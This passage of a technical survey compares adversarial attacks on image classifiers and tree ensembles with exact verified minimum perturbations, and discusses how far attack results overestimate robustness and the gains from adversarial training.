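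Take the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 with the original at (2, 1), and suppose the binary search ends at (0.33, 1). The boundary point nearest the original is (1.4, 0.2), which is 1.33 along the boundary from where the search ended. If r permits a step of that length, the attack reaches the exact minimum in one step. If r permits steps of only 0.5, the attack needs three.

This starting point also reduces the problem with Mądry's filters. If the original is a 4 and the starting image is a 9, some pixels are white in the 9 but black in the 4. Where those pixels are still brighter than 0.3 at the boundary, the filters are active and the gradient shows how much each pixel contributes to the wrong label. The gradient is still zero for pixels that are black in both images, but the attack can succeed without changing them.

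Brendel and colleagues gave every attack five repetitions and tuned its settings for each model. The median ℓ2 distances in untargeted attacks included these results:

| Model | C&W | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's MNIST network | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST network with a provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Mądry's CIFAR-10 network | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit pairing, small ImageNet images | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

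An outside evaluation had already broken logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The attack's advantage was large on the two MNIST networks and very small on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, which fits the other evidence that ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks do not mask their gradients in this way.

The 1.15 on Mądry's MNIST network is also below the Boundary Attack's 1.4, although the two figures come from different experiments. When an attack searches along the decision boundary, gradients appear more useful than labels, even on this gradient-masked network.

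The Brendel–Bethge attack also beat PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 0.33, slightly above the training budget of 0.3, it reduced the network's accuracy to 49.1%, while PGD reduced it to 60.1%. A budget above 0.3 lets black pixels pass the filters' thresholds, so PGD may face the same difficulty here as in the ℓ2 norm. Mądry and colleagues had also seen accuracy drop sharply just above 0.3.

### How much the starting point contributed

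Brendel and colleagues varied the number of repetitions and the step limit, but they did not report what happens if their attack starts somewhere else. The best available evidence is a comparison of different attacks on Mądry's network, using the medians from the 2018 and 2019 experiments:

| Attack | Information | Starting point | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Gradients | Original image | 9.0 |
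| C&W, tuned | Gradients | At or near the original | 3.24 |
| DDN, tuned | Gradients | Original image | 1.59 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Misclassified noise | 1.4 |
| Brendel–Bethge | Gradients | Misclassified real image | 1.15 |

DDN starts at the original image, yet it closes about four fifths of the gap between C&W and the Brendel–Bethge attack. It approaches the boundary from both sides, so it soon works near the boundary too. This suggests that staying near the boundary matters more than starting on the far side of it. But DDN does not always manage this. On Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network, accuracy was 63.9% under DDN and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack.

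The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) provides stronger evidence. Croce and Hein (2019) developed it from DeepFool's idea in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, FAB starts at the original image and approximates the boundary by a flat surface. DeepFool always moves to the point on this surface closest to its current position, even if that takes it farther from the original than necessary. FAB aims for a compromise between that point and the point on the surface closest to the original. When the label changes, DeepFool stops, whereas FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and keeps searching.

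On an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the average ℓ2 distance was 4.95 for DeepFool, 1.76 for C&W and 1.12 for FAB. The average ℓ1 distance was 8.26 for EAD, an ℓ1 relative of C&W, and 3.36 for FAB. The table above gives medians, so these averages can't be used to rank FAB against the Brendel–Bethge attack. But they do show that a gradient attack can find short perturbations on such a network without starting from a misclassified image.

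FAB starts where the three threshold filters give no gradient for black pixels. It probably succeeds because a weak gradient remains, from white pixels and from filters with very small weights. The linear formula divides the score by the length of the gradient, so a weak gradient produces a very long step, which can carry many pixels past their thresholds. FAB can use this step to cross the boundary and then move back toward the original image. DeepFool would stop at the first misclassified image it reached, far from the original, which would also explain its median of 9.0.

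C&W's average of 1.76 in this experiment is also much lower than its tuned median of 3.24 in Brendel and colleagues' comparison. The networks, images and settings may have differed, but a gap this large means some of the apparent advantage of decision-based attacks came from weak runs of C&W.

Most later minimum-norm attacks no longer required a misclassified starting point. Pintor and colleagues list this as an advantage of FMN over the Brendel–Bethge attack. The attack in Matyasko and Chau's *PDPGD* (2021) can also start anywhere. It adjusts the perturbation and the penalty for a correct label at the same time, whereas C&W repeats its whole search for each penalty value. Matyasko and Chau report smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in all four norms on MNIST, and they call the Brendel–Bethge attack's results sub-optimal.

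The Brendel–Bethge attack performs well on Mądry's network except in the ℓ0 norm. Its published ℓ0 score of 0.07143 is a fraction of the 784 pixels, so the median perturbation is 56 pixels. The older Pointwise Attack, which uses only predicted labels, needed only 4 pixels.

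## Models whose exact minimum perturbation can be computed

The smallest distance that any attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. Comparing attacks can show that one of them overestimated the minimum, as DeepFool did on Mądry's MNIST network, but not how close the best attack came to it. Measuring the remaining gap requires a proof that no closer adversarial example exists.

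For a linear classifier, the formula for the distance to the decision boundary proves that no smaller perturbation changes the classification. Exact minimum perturbations can also be computed for tree ensembles and ReLU networks because both divide the input space into a finite number of regions. A tree ensemble gives every input in a region the same score, and a ReLU network is linear within each region. A solver can rule out large groups of regions at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Exact distances are therefore available mainly for tree ensembles of moderate size and very small networks.

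### Two trees worked by hand

A decision tree compares input values with thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from its trees to get a score, and the sign of the score determines the class. A small change to the input usually crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. Score-based attacks that estimate a gradient from small changes have the same problem. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that one of them, ZOO, breaks down on tree ensembles, though less so on random forests, while HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) avoids the problem because it uses only labels.

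Consider an ensemble of two trees and an original input at (0.2, 0.2). Tree A first asks whether x₁ is below 0.5. If not, it returns 1. If so, it asks whether x₂ is below 0.7, and returns −3 for yes and 3 for no. Tree B asks whether x₂ is below 0.4, and returns −2 for yes and 1 for no. The three thresholds create six boxes:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score (A + B) | Nearest point to the original | ℓ2 distance |
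|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.4 | −3 − 2 = −5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| below 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 | −3 + 1 = −2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 |
| below 0.5 | 0.7 or more | 3 + 1 = 4 | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 or more | below 0.4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | 1 + 1 = 2 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.58 |

Three boxes have a positive score, and the nearest is 0.36 away. That distance is the exact minimum because the table covers every possible input. In the ℓ0 norm, the minimum is 1, since raising x₂ alone to 0.7 changes the class.

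A real ensemble has far too many boxes to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold question gets a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example these are p₁ for x₁ < 0.5, p₂ for x₂ < 0.4 and p₃ for x₂ < 0.7. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ stand for tree A's leaves with values −3, 3 and 1, and b₁ and b₂ for tree B's leaves with values −2 and 1. The program is:

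minimise 0.09(1 − p₁) + 0.04(1 − p₂) + 0.21(1 − p₃), subject to:

1. p₂ ≤ p₃, because any x₂ below 0.4 is also below 0.7.
2. a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1, so that each tree uses one leaf.
3. p₁ = a₁ + a₂, a₁ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − a₂ and p₂ = b₁, so that the leaves match the answers.
4. −3a₁ + 3a₂ + a₃ − 2b₁ + b₂ ≥ 0, so that the class changes.

The solver minimises the squared ℓ2 distance. The solution has p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which gives a squared distance of 0.13 and so a distance of 0.36. Without the first constraint, the solver could combine tree A's leaf for x₂ ≥ 0.7 with tree B's leaf for x₂ < 0.4. The score would be 1, but no input reaches both leaves.

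The solver uses branch and bound. It fixes some of the variables, which leaves a group of possible solutions, and computes a lower bound on the distance for that group. If the bound is no smaller than the smallest distance found so far, the solver discards the group. Once no groups are left to search, the smallest distance found is the proven minimum.

Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to tree ensembles that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and found them less robust than every other type of model they tested, in all four norms. They used attacks to estimate the distances for a neural network and a support vector machine, so those distances may be too large. But they computed exact distances for two linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers, and these were also more robust than the tree ensembles.

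Even for tree ensembles, the exact method can take too long. Kantchelian and colleagues trained another ensemble of 1,000 trees on adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels, and the solver had not finished after a day. They reported the best solution it had found after an hour, which is again only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a tree, so that any input with a positive score gives a solution to the formula.

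### How far decision-based attacks are from the minimum on trees

Decision-based attacks run on trees without changes, but the shape of the boundary makes them get stuck. Suppose an attack has reached (0.2, 0.7) in the example, at a distance of 0.5. Every small step that keeps the wrong label increases the distance from the original, and the attack rejects such steps. To reach the minimum at (0.5, 0.4), it would have to follow the boundary through (0.5, 0.7), where the distance is 0.58.

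*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) introduces LT-Attack, a white-box attack designed to avoid this trap. It changes the leaf that one tree uses, keeps the other trees' leaves fixed, and moves to the nearest point that gives this combination of leaves. From (0.2, 0.7), it can switch tree A to the leaf with value 1 while keeping tree B's leaf the same. The nearest such point is (0.5, 0.4), so one step reaches the minimum. The attack needs the thresholds and leaf values but no gradient.

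Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with HSJA, Sign-OPT and the exact solver on boosted tree ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives each attack's average ℓ∞ distance divided by the exact average, and the time per input:

| Dataset | Input values | Sign-OPT | HSJA | LT-Attack | LT-Attack time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.002 s | 0.08 s |
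| Breast cancer | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.01 s |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 28 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 s | 52 min |
| Covtype (forest types) | 54 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.14 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
| Webspam | 254 | 16 | 29 | 1.25 | 0.05 s | 28 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 14 | 8.4 | 2.07 | 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 12 | 5.0 | 2.15 | 0.37 s | 15 min |

The decision-based attacks find perturbations close to the minimum when the input has about ten values, but far from it when the input has hundreds. On MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, HSJA's distance was 34 times the minimum, compared with 1.7 times for LT-Attack. Part of this gap may arise because LT-Attack used 20 starting points and the decision-based attacks used one. More starts can shorten their perturbations, but the running time grows in proportion. The decision-based attacks are also slower than LT-Attack. On Fashion-MNIST,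 HSJA took 1.8 seconds per image and Sign-OPT took 4.4.

In the MNIST row, the true minimum distance averaged 0.014. LT-Attack averaged 0.029, and the next best attack, a random search called Cube, averaged 0.056. Comparing the attacks only with each other would not have shown that LT-Attack's average was about twice the minimum. LT-Attack did better on random forests, where its average ℓ2 distance was within 7% of the minimum on all nine datasets.

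Overestimates of this size can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks on ensembles trained to resist worst-case perturbations. These are the average ℓ∞ distances on MNIST:

| Method | Ordinary ensemble | Robust ensemble | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |
| LT-Attack | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
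| HSJA | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |

The exact solver ran on fewer images than the attacks, but this can't account for such large differences. The attacks overestimated the fragile ensemble's distances much more than the robust one's, so most of the benefit of robust training didn't show in their results. On Mądry's MNIST network, the gradient attacks had instead exaggerated the benefit.

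If an exact solution takes too long, a lower bound can still limit the error in an attack's estimate. On the ordinary MNIST ensemble, a faster verification method gave a lower bound of 0.011 on the average ℓ∞ distance in about nine seconds per image. LT-Attack gave an upper bound of 0.029. In the ℓ2 norm the range was much wider, from 0.013 to 0.072, and the exact average was 0.043.

### Newer exact results for trees

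Much of the recent work on exact solvers comes from research on explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model's decision to change, and finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding the minimum perturbation. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces a constraint programming solver that represents each input value by the interval it falls in and does not need to express the trees as linear constraints. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes a method that maps the ensemble in advance, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem for every input. According to the same paper, approximate searches can overstate how much a person would need to change. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) instead restricts the model, using ensembles in which a perturbation aimed at one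 tree does not affect the path through another, so the best attack is a sum of separate attacks on single trees.

In a test from November 2026, an exact search agreed with black-box results for tree ensembles that detect attacks in network traffic records (Zaro, 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*). The attacker could alter 42 features, such as packet sizes and timing, by up to 0.2 on a standardised scale. Under SimBA, a score-based attack, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the malicious traffic and a boosted ensemble 99.7%. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range and could miss a threshold between them, so Zaro added a search that tests values on both sides of the thresholds. Detection was then 99.7% for both models, and an exact mixed-integer search confirmed the tree ensembles' results.

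This agreement is about accuracy at a fixed budget, however, so the black-box searches could still overestimate the distances themselves.

### C&W against verified minima

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how close C&W comes to the minimum on a small MNIST network with about 20,000 weights. The researchers used Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. A binary search over distances then locates the minimum to within 0.001. They attacked each of ten images towards all nine wrong classes, giving 90 cases for each network and norm.

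In the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. In those cases, C&W's average distance was 0.042, compared with a verified minimum of 0.038. The minimum was on average about 12% lower than C&W's result, both on this network and on an adversarially trained version, where Reluplex finished 81 cases. In the ℓ1 norm, the minimum was on average 6% lower on the adversarially trained network.

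The ℓ1 result is notable because gradient attacks in that norm had failed badly on larger ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks. The small network had no convolutional filters and may never have developed the thresholds that caused those failures.

In some cases the verified minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the distance the C&W attack found. The attack had got stuck in local minima because the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Gradient descent found that example when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards it. Small random steps did not help much, so random restarts would probably not have fixed these cases.

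C&W still measured the effect of adversarial training accurately. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. C&W's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Its overestimates were proportionally similar on both networks, so they almost cancelled out in the ratio, unlike those of the attacks on MNIST trees. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimum.

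### Seven attacks on small networks

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and computed exact ℓ∞ distances with MIPVerify, which also uses mixed-integer programming. The table shows by how much each attack overestimated the distance, averaged over nine networks per dataset:

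| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| C&W | 18% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Smallest result from all seven | 4% | 2% |

The seventh attack, a close relative of PGD, performed about as well as PGD. No single attack was best on both datasets. The Brendel–Bethge attack's average of 509% seems to be mostly due to its settings, since a faster configuration reduced it to 51%. Even so, removing the attack from the MNIST pool raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. An attack with a poor average can still find the closest adversarial example on images where the others fail.

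A straight line fitted to the pool's distances also explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so Marro and Lombardi suggest that a researcher could correct the overestimate. The researcher would have to derive the correction from networks whose exact distances are known, though, and it might be wrong for a different kind of network.

These results provide little evidence about decision-based attacks on neural networks. Carlini and colleagues tested only C&W, and the only gradient-free attack Marro and Lombardi tested was uniform noise. The large errors on trees can't be assumed to carry over to neural networks, because they come partly from the sharp corners of the trees' box-shaped decision regions, while the boundaries of neural networks are often nearly flat near ordinary images.

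### Why small models may mislead

Exact solvers finish easy cases more often than hard ones. On the ordinary network, C&W's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the cases that Reluplex finished but 0.063 for all 90, so the finished cases were mostly those with a nearby adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which MIPVerify could not prove an optimum, and on one CIFAR-10 architecture with ordinary training, it proved one for only 56% of the images. The attacks may be less accurate on the cases that the solvers could not finish.

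The networks are also far from typical. Marro and Lombardi's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of clean images correctly, and their comparison took about 45,000 processor-core hours. Their adversarial training on MNIST allowed changes of only 0.05 per pixel, compared with 0.3 for Mądry's network, so it was unlikely to produce filters that ignore changes up to 0.3. On Mądry's network, DeepFool's median was nearly eight times the Brendel–Bethge attack's 1.15. The 22% error on small networks may therefore not hold for larger ones.

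Verification is slowly extending to other norms. *FocusBranch* (2026) can prove that no change to a given number of pixels alters the class. If an adversarial example with one more changed pixel is found, that pixel count is the exact ℓ0 minimum. Its comparisons with earlier verifiers cover three, four and six changed pixels, and it succeeds less often as the number grows.

An exact distance computed for the mathematical model may not hold for the software that runs it, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes an MNIST network that classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The network was designed to do this, so ordinary networks should differ much less, but the verifiers tested in the paper did not account for all such differences.

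## Adversarially trained ImageNet models under both kinds of attack

ImageNet networks are too large for exact solvers, so comparing two of them requires attacks. The comparison is still sound if the attack overestimates both distances by the same factor. This condition failed on the MNIST tree ensembles, where HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) detected only a small part of the benefit of robust training. In 2021, researchers found that different attacks also gave different estimates of the benefit of adversarial training for an ImageNet network, and they attributed this to the shape of the decision boundary.

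### Robustness gain

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, compared a regular ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They defined the robustness gain as

η = (ℓ2 perturbation needed on the adversarially trained network) / (ℓ2 perturbation needed on the regular network).

Over 1,000 images, DeepFool, the white-box attack in the comparison, needed a perturbation of 3.618 on the adversarially trained network and 0.209 on the regular one. The gain, which is the ratio of the two, is about 17. A gain of 1 would mean that adversarial training made no difference.

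Rahmati and colleagues then ran three decision-based attacks, the Boundary Attack, HSJA and GeoDA, on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. At any number of queries, each attack needed a larger perturbation on the adversarially trained network. But the gain was smaller than with DeepFool, and it rose as the attacks used more queries. They concluded that adversarial training helps less when the attacker knows less about the model, so it is much more effective against white-box attacks than against the black-box attacks a deployed system is likely to face.

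### How a flat boundary helps an attacker

HSJA and GeoDA estimate the boundary's normal at one point and use it to decide where to search next. A flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so the estimate is equally good at any other point, but if the boundary curves, the estimate becomes less accurate as the search moves away.

On the curved boundary from the earlier DeepFool example, where the score is x₁x₂ − 1, GeoDA can find a boundary point that is too far away even when its estimate of the normal is exact. The original is at (3, 1), and the nearest boundary point is 0.66 away. Suppose GeoDA has found the boundary point (1, 1) and correctly estimated the normal there as (0.71, 0.71). Searching from the original along this direction, it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.83, which is 25% too far. It needs a second estimate, at the new boundary point, to get within 1% of the minimum.

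Rahmati and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it farther away. They argue that the flatness helps decision-based attacks, which offsets part of the added distance. Their main evidence is that GeoDA and HSJA needed almost the same perturbation on the regular network, but GeoDA needed a much smaller one than HSJA on the adversarially trained network. This fits their explanation because they had designed GeoDA for nearly flat boundaries.

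DeepFool also converged in fewer steps on the adversarially trained network than on the regular one, with a median of 2 iterations instead of 4 and a maximum of 4 instead of 15. It would need only one iteration on a linear classifier. For one image, the researchers compared how the difference between the scores of the original and the wrong class changed along DeepFool's path and along a straight line to the final adversarial example. The changes were almost the same on the adversarially trained network but differed much more on the regular one.

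In a later experiment, by contrast, DeepFool averaged 23 gradient computations on a regular ResNet-50 and 34 on an adversarially trained one (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023, *SuperDeepFool*). The two results do not necessarily conflict, because gradient computations aren't the same as iterations and the experiments may have used different adversarially trained networks. Still, faster convergence is not a dependable sign of a flatter boundary.

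### Curvature compared with distance

Whether a flatter boundary helps an attacker depends on how far the attack has to search. Over a short distance, the boundary's normal turns by roughly the curvature times the distance travelled. Adversarial training increases the distance the attack has to search, so if it halved the curvature but doubled that distance, the normal would turn as much as before and an earlier estimate of it would be just as inaccurate.

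Measurements on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computed a normalised curvature for three networks of the same type by dividing the size of the second derivatives by the length of the gradient. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had trained on adversarial examples from DDN and from SuperDeepFool, a new white-box attack. SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient at that point, and repeats the process if the shorter perturbation no longer changes the label. The last column of this table multiplies the curvature by the median distance that SuperDeepFool found:

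| Training | Normalised curvature | Median ℓ2 distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial, with DDN | 4.3 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial, with SuperDeepFool | 1.7 | 1.01 | 1.7 |

The product falls by a factor of two to four, so adversarial training reduced these networks' curvature by a larger factor than it increased the distance. This only loosely supports the proposed cause, because the curvature is averaged over the images rather than over points on the boundary, and it describes the most curved direction at each image. The products are therefore useful for comparing the networks but do not give the angle through which a normal turns. The ImageNet networks could also behave differently from these.

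### Weaker white-box attacks also give smaller gains

If a low gain came from the attacker's lack of information, all white-box attacks should give about the same gain. They don't. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven minimum-norm attacks on their two ResNet-50 networks, including ALMA, which adjusts its penalty for a correct label as it runs. These are the median ℓ2 distances, with the gain calculated from them:

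| Attack | Regular | Adversarially trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| C&W | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 |

All seven attacks had full access to the gradients, but the measured gain from adversarial training was twice as large with the strongest attack as with the weakest. DeepFool's perturbation was 3.4 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on the regular network but only 1.7 times as long on the adversarially trained one. A smaller gain can therefore result from a weaker search, regardless of what information the attacker has.

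DeepFool's gain was 4.4 in this experiment and 17 in the 2021 one. Different adversarially trained networks could explain the difference, as could different averages, since Rahmati and colleagues do not say whether their distances are means or medians. Because DeepFool's gain varied between the experiments, 17 should not be treated as a fixed white-box value when judging the black-box gains. If DeepFool's gain had also been 4.4 in 2021, the decision-based attacks might not have looked so different from it.

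### A smaller ratio with the same difference

Flatness isn't needed to explain why the gain rises with the number of queries. Suppose that the true minimum distance is 0.1 on a regular network and 0.8 on a robust one, so the true gain is 8. A decision-based attack starts from a noisy image at a distance of 100 in both cases. It then removes the same share of the excess distance on both networks, so neither boundary is easier to search than the other. The results depend on how much of the excess it has removed:

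| Excess removed | Regular network | Robust network | Gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.70 |

When 1% of the excess remains, the attack overestimates the minimum by a factor of 11 on the regular network and 2.2 on the robust one. The gain is then only 1.6, although the perturbation the robust network needs is still longer by about 0.7, as it is at the true minimum. The example reproduces both of the 2021 findings without any difference in curvature: the gain is below the white-box value, and it rises with the number of queries.

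Real decision-based attacks leave a large excess. On a regular ResNet-50, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, measured these median ℓ2 distances over 1,000 images:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

SuperDeepFool's median distance on a regular ResNet-50 was 0.09, so HSJA's is about 150 times as large after 1,000 queries and 20 times as large after 20,000. HSJA's gain after 1,000 queries would match SuperDeepFool's 8.9 only if its perturbation on the adversarially trained network were about 119 long. A perturbation of that size would change a typical pixel value by nearly a third of the full brightness range, which is close to replacing the photograph with noise. HSJA's gain is therefore almost certain to be low at small query budgets.

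However, the flat-boundary calculation for HSJA does give flatness some role. If both boundaries were perfectly flat, the same number of queries would lengthen both minimum perturbations by the same factor, and the gain would not fall. The observed fall must therefore come from curvature, the starting distance or both, and the 2021 experiment does not separate them.

GeoDA's advantage over HSJA is better evidence for flatness, because both attacks targeted the same network with the same number of queries. Reza and colleagues similarly found that their attack, CGBA, which also relies on estimated normals, did much better than the earlier attacks on 200 images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They suggest flatness as a plausible reason.

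But GeoDA and CGBA had another advantage in Reza and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, because they searched only smooth, low-frequency perturbations while HSJA searched all of them. If adversarial training makes the boundary's normal smoother, the restricted attacks would benefit even if the curvature stayed the same. GeoDA depends heavily on this restriction. When every attack searched the full space on a regular CIFAR-10 network, GeoDA's median distance after 20,000 queries was 1.12, compared with 0.14 for HSJA and 0.135 for CGBA. Running HSJA and GeoDA in the same subspace on both ImageNet networks would show how much of GeoDA's advantage comes from flatness.

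### What a smaller gain means in practice

The gain measures how much adversarial training improves on a regular network under a particular attack, which helps someone decide whether to train a model adversarially when attackers can send only a few queries. After 1,000 queries, HSJA's perturbation on the regular ResNet-50 still changed a typical pixel value by about nine brightness levels. The query limit already provided much of the protection, so adversarial training could add proportionally less.

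An attacker needs to find a small enough perturbation with the queries they have, which this ratio doesn't measure. In the 2021 experiment, the adversarially trained network was harder to fool by this standard for every attack and query budget, so the results don't show that a black-box attacker can get around adversarial training. They show that a weak attack makes the regular network look more robust than it is, which leaves less room for a proportional improvement.

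### Black-box attacks with a fixed budget

Researchers in Luxembourg measured success rates instead of distances in a benchmark that first appeared in December 2024. They ran 13 black-box attacks on a standard ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or four brightness levels. Nine of the attacks were purely transfer-based, and four sent queries to the target. These are the results for three of the 13, with a larger budget in the last column:

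| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 32.7% |

GHOST computes adversarial examples on random variations of one substitute model. BASES uses ten substitutes and adjusts the weight given to each according to the target's responses. TREMBA learns a compact set of perturbation patterns from substitutes, then searches that set by querying the target.

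These success rates are compatible with the 2021 finding, because a small gain in distance can greatly lower the success rate at a fixed budget. In the example above, an attack that had removed 99% of the excess needed a perturbation of 1.10 on the regular network and 1.79 on the robust one. With a budget of 1.5, it would succeed on the first and fail on the second, although the gain is only a factor of 1.6. If the distances varied little from image to image, its success rate could fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

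In the table, all three attacks fooled the standard network on more than half the images with a budget of 4/255, but none fooled the adversarially trained one on half the images even with 16/255. Adversarial training therefore made the budget needed to fool half the images more than four times as large, so it also improved robustness against these black-box attacks in relative terms. This is an ℓ∞ result for attacks that mostly rely on substitutes, and it does not give the ℓ2 gain for HSJA or GeoDA.

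The benchmark included one decision-based attack, SignFlip, which flips the signs of random parts of the perturbation and keeps the changes that help. With 1,000 queries, it fooled the adversarially trained network on 4.3% of images. Square, a score-based random search, succeeded on 16% with the same number of queries. AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, succeeded on 43.8%. A researcher using only the black-box attacks would have missed most of the adversarial examples within this budget.

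To test whether more computation would help, the researchers gave BASES and TREMBA four times as much. TREMBA's success rate on the adversarially trained network rose only from 3.6% to 5.2%, and BASES did not improve. This is good evidence that both attacks had reached their limits, but little evidence that SignFlip had, because other decision-based attacks improve greatly between 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

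The benchmark also tested nine defended models, and those that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted black-box attacks better too. AutoAttack's success rate was 50.5% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 26.0% against Swin-L, a much larger transformer with stronger adversarial training and extensive data augmentation. Between the same two models, Square's success rate fell from 20.6% to 8.7% and SignFlip's from 4.6% to 1.7%. Model size alone mattered less. Among the models with the strongest training, the larger versions resisted AutoAttack slightly better than the smaller ones but resisted the black-box attacks no better.

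One defence, which combined a robust network with a standard one, did not fit the pattern. AutoAttack succeeded on only 25.5% of its images, the lowest rate of the nine, but BASES succeeded on 4.8%, the highest rate and almost four times its rate on Swin-L. The researchers suggest that adversarial examples computed on standard substitutes transferred to the standard network inside the defence.

### Matching the substitute to the target

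All the transfer results so far came from substitutes with ordinary training. When the researchers used robust substitutes instead, the success rates changed in opposite directions for standard and robust targets:

| Target | Attack | Standard substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Robust Swin-L | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |
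| | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Robust and standard combined | GHOST | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| | BASES | 4.8% | 11.8% |

Robust substitutes lowered the success rate on the standard target by an average of 35 percentage points across all the attacks, but raised it on the robust targets by an average of 6.4 points. GHOST's success rate on Swin-L became 15 times as high. The combined defence was no longer easier to fool than Swin-L, which supports the idea that the defence's standard component had been its weak point.

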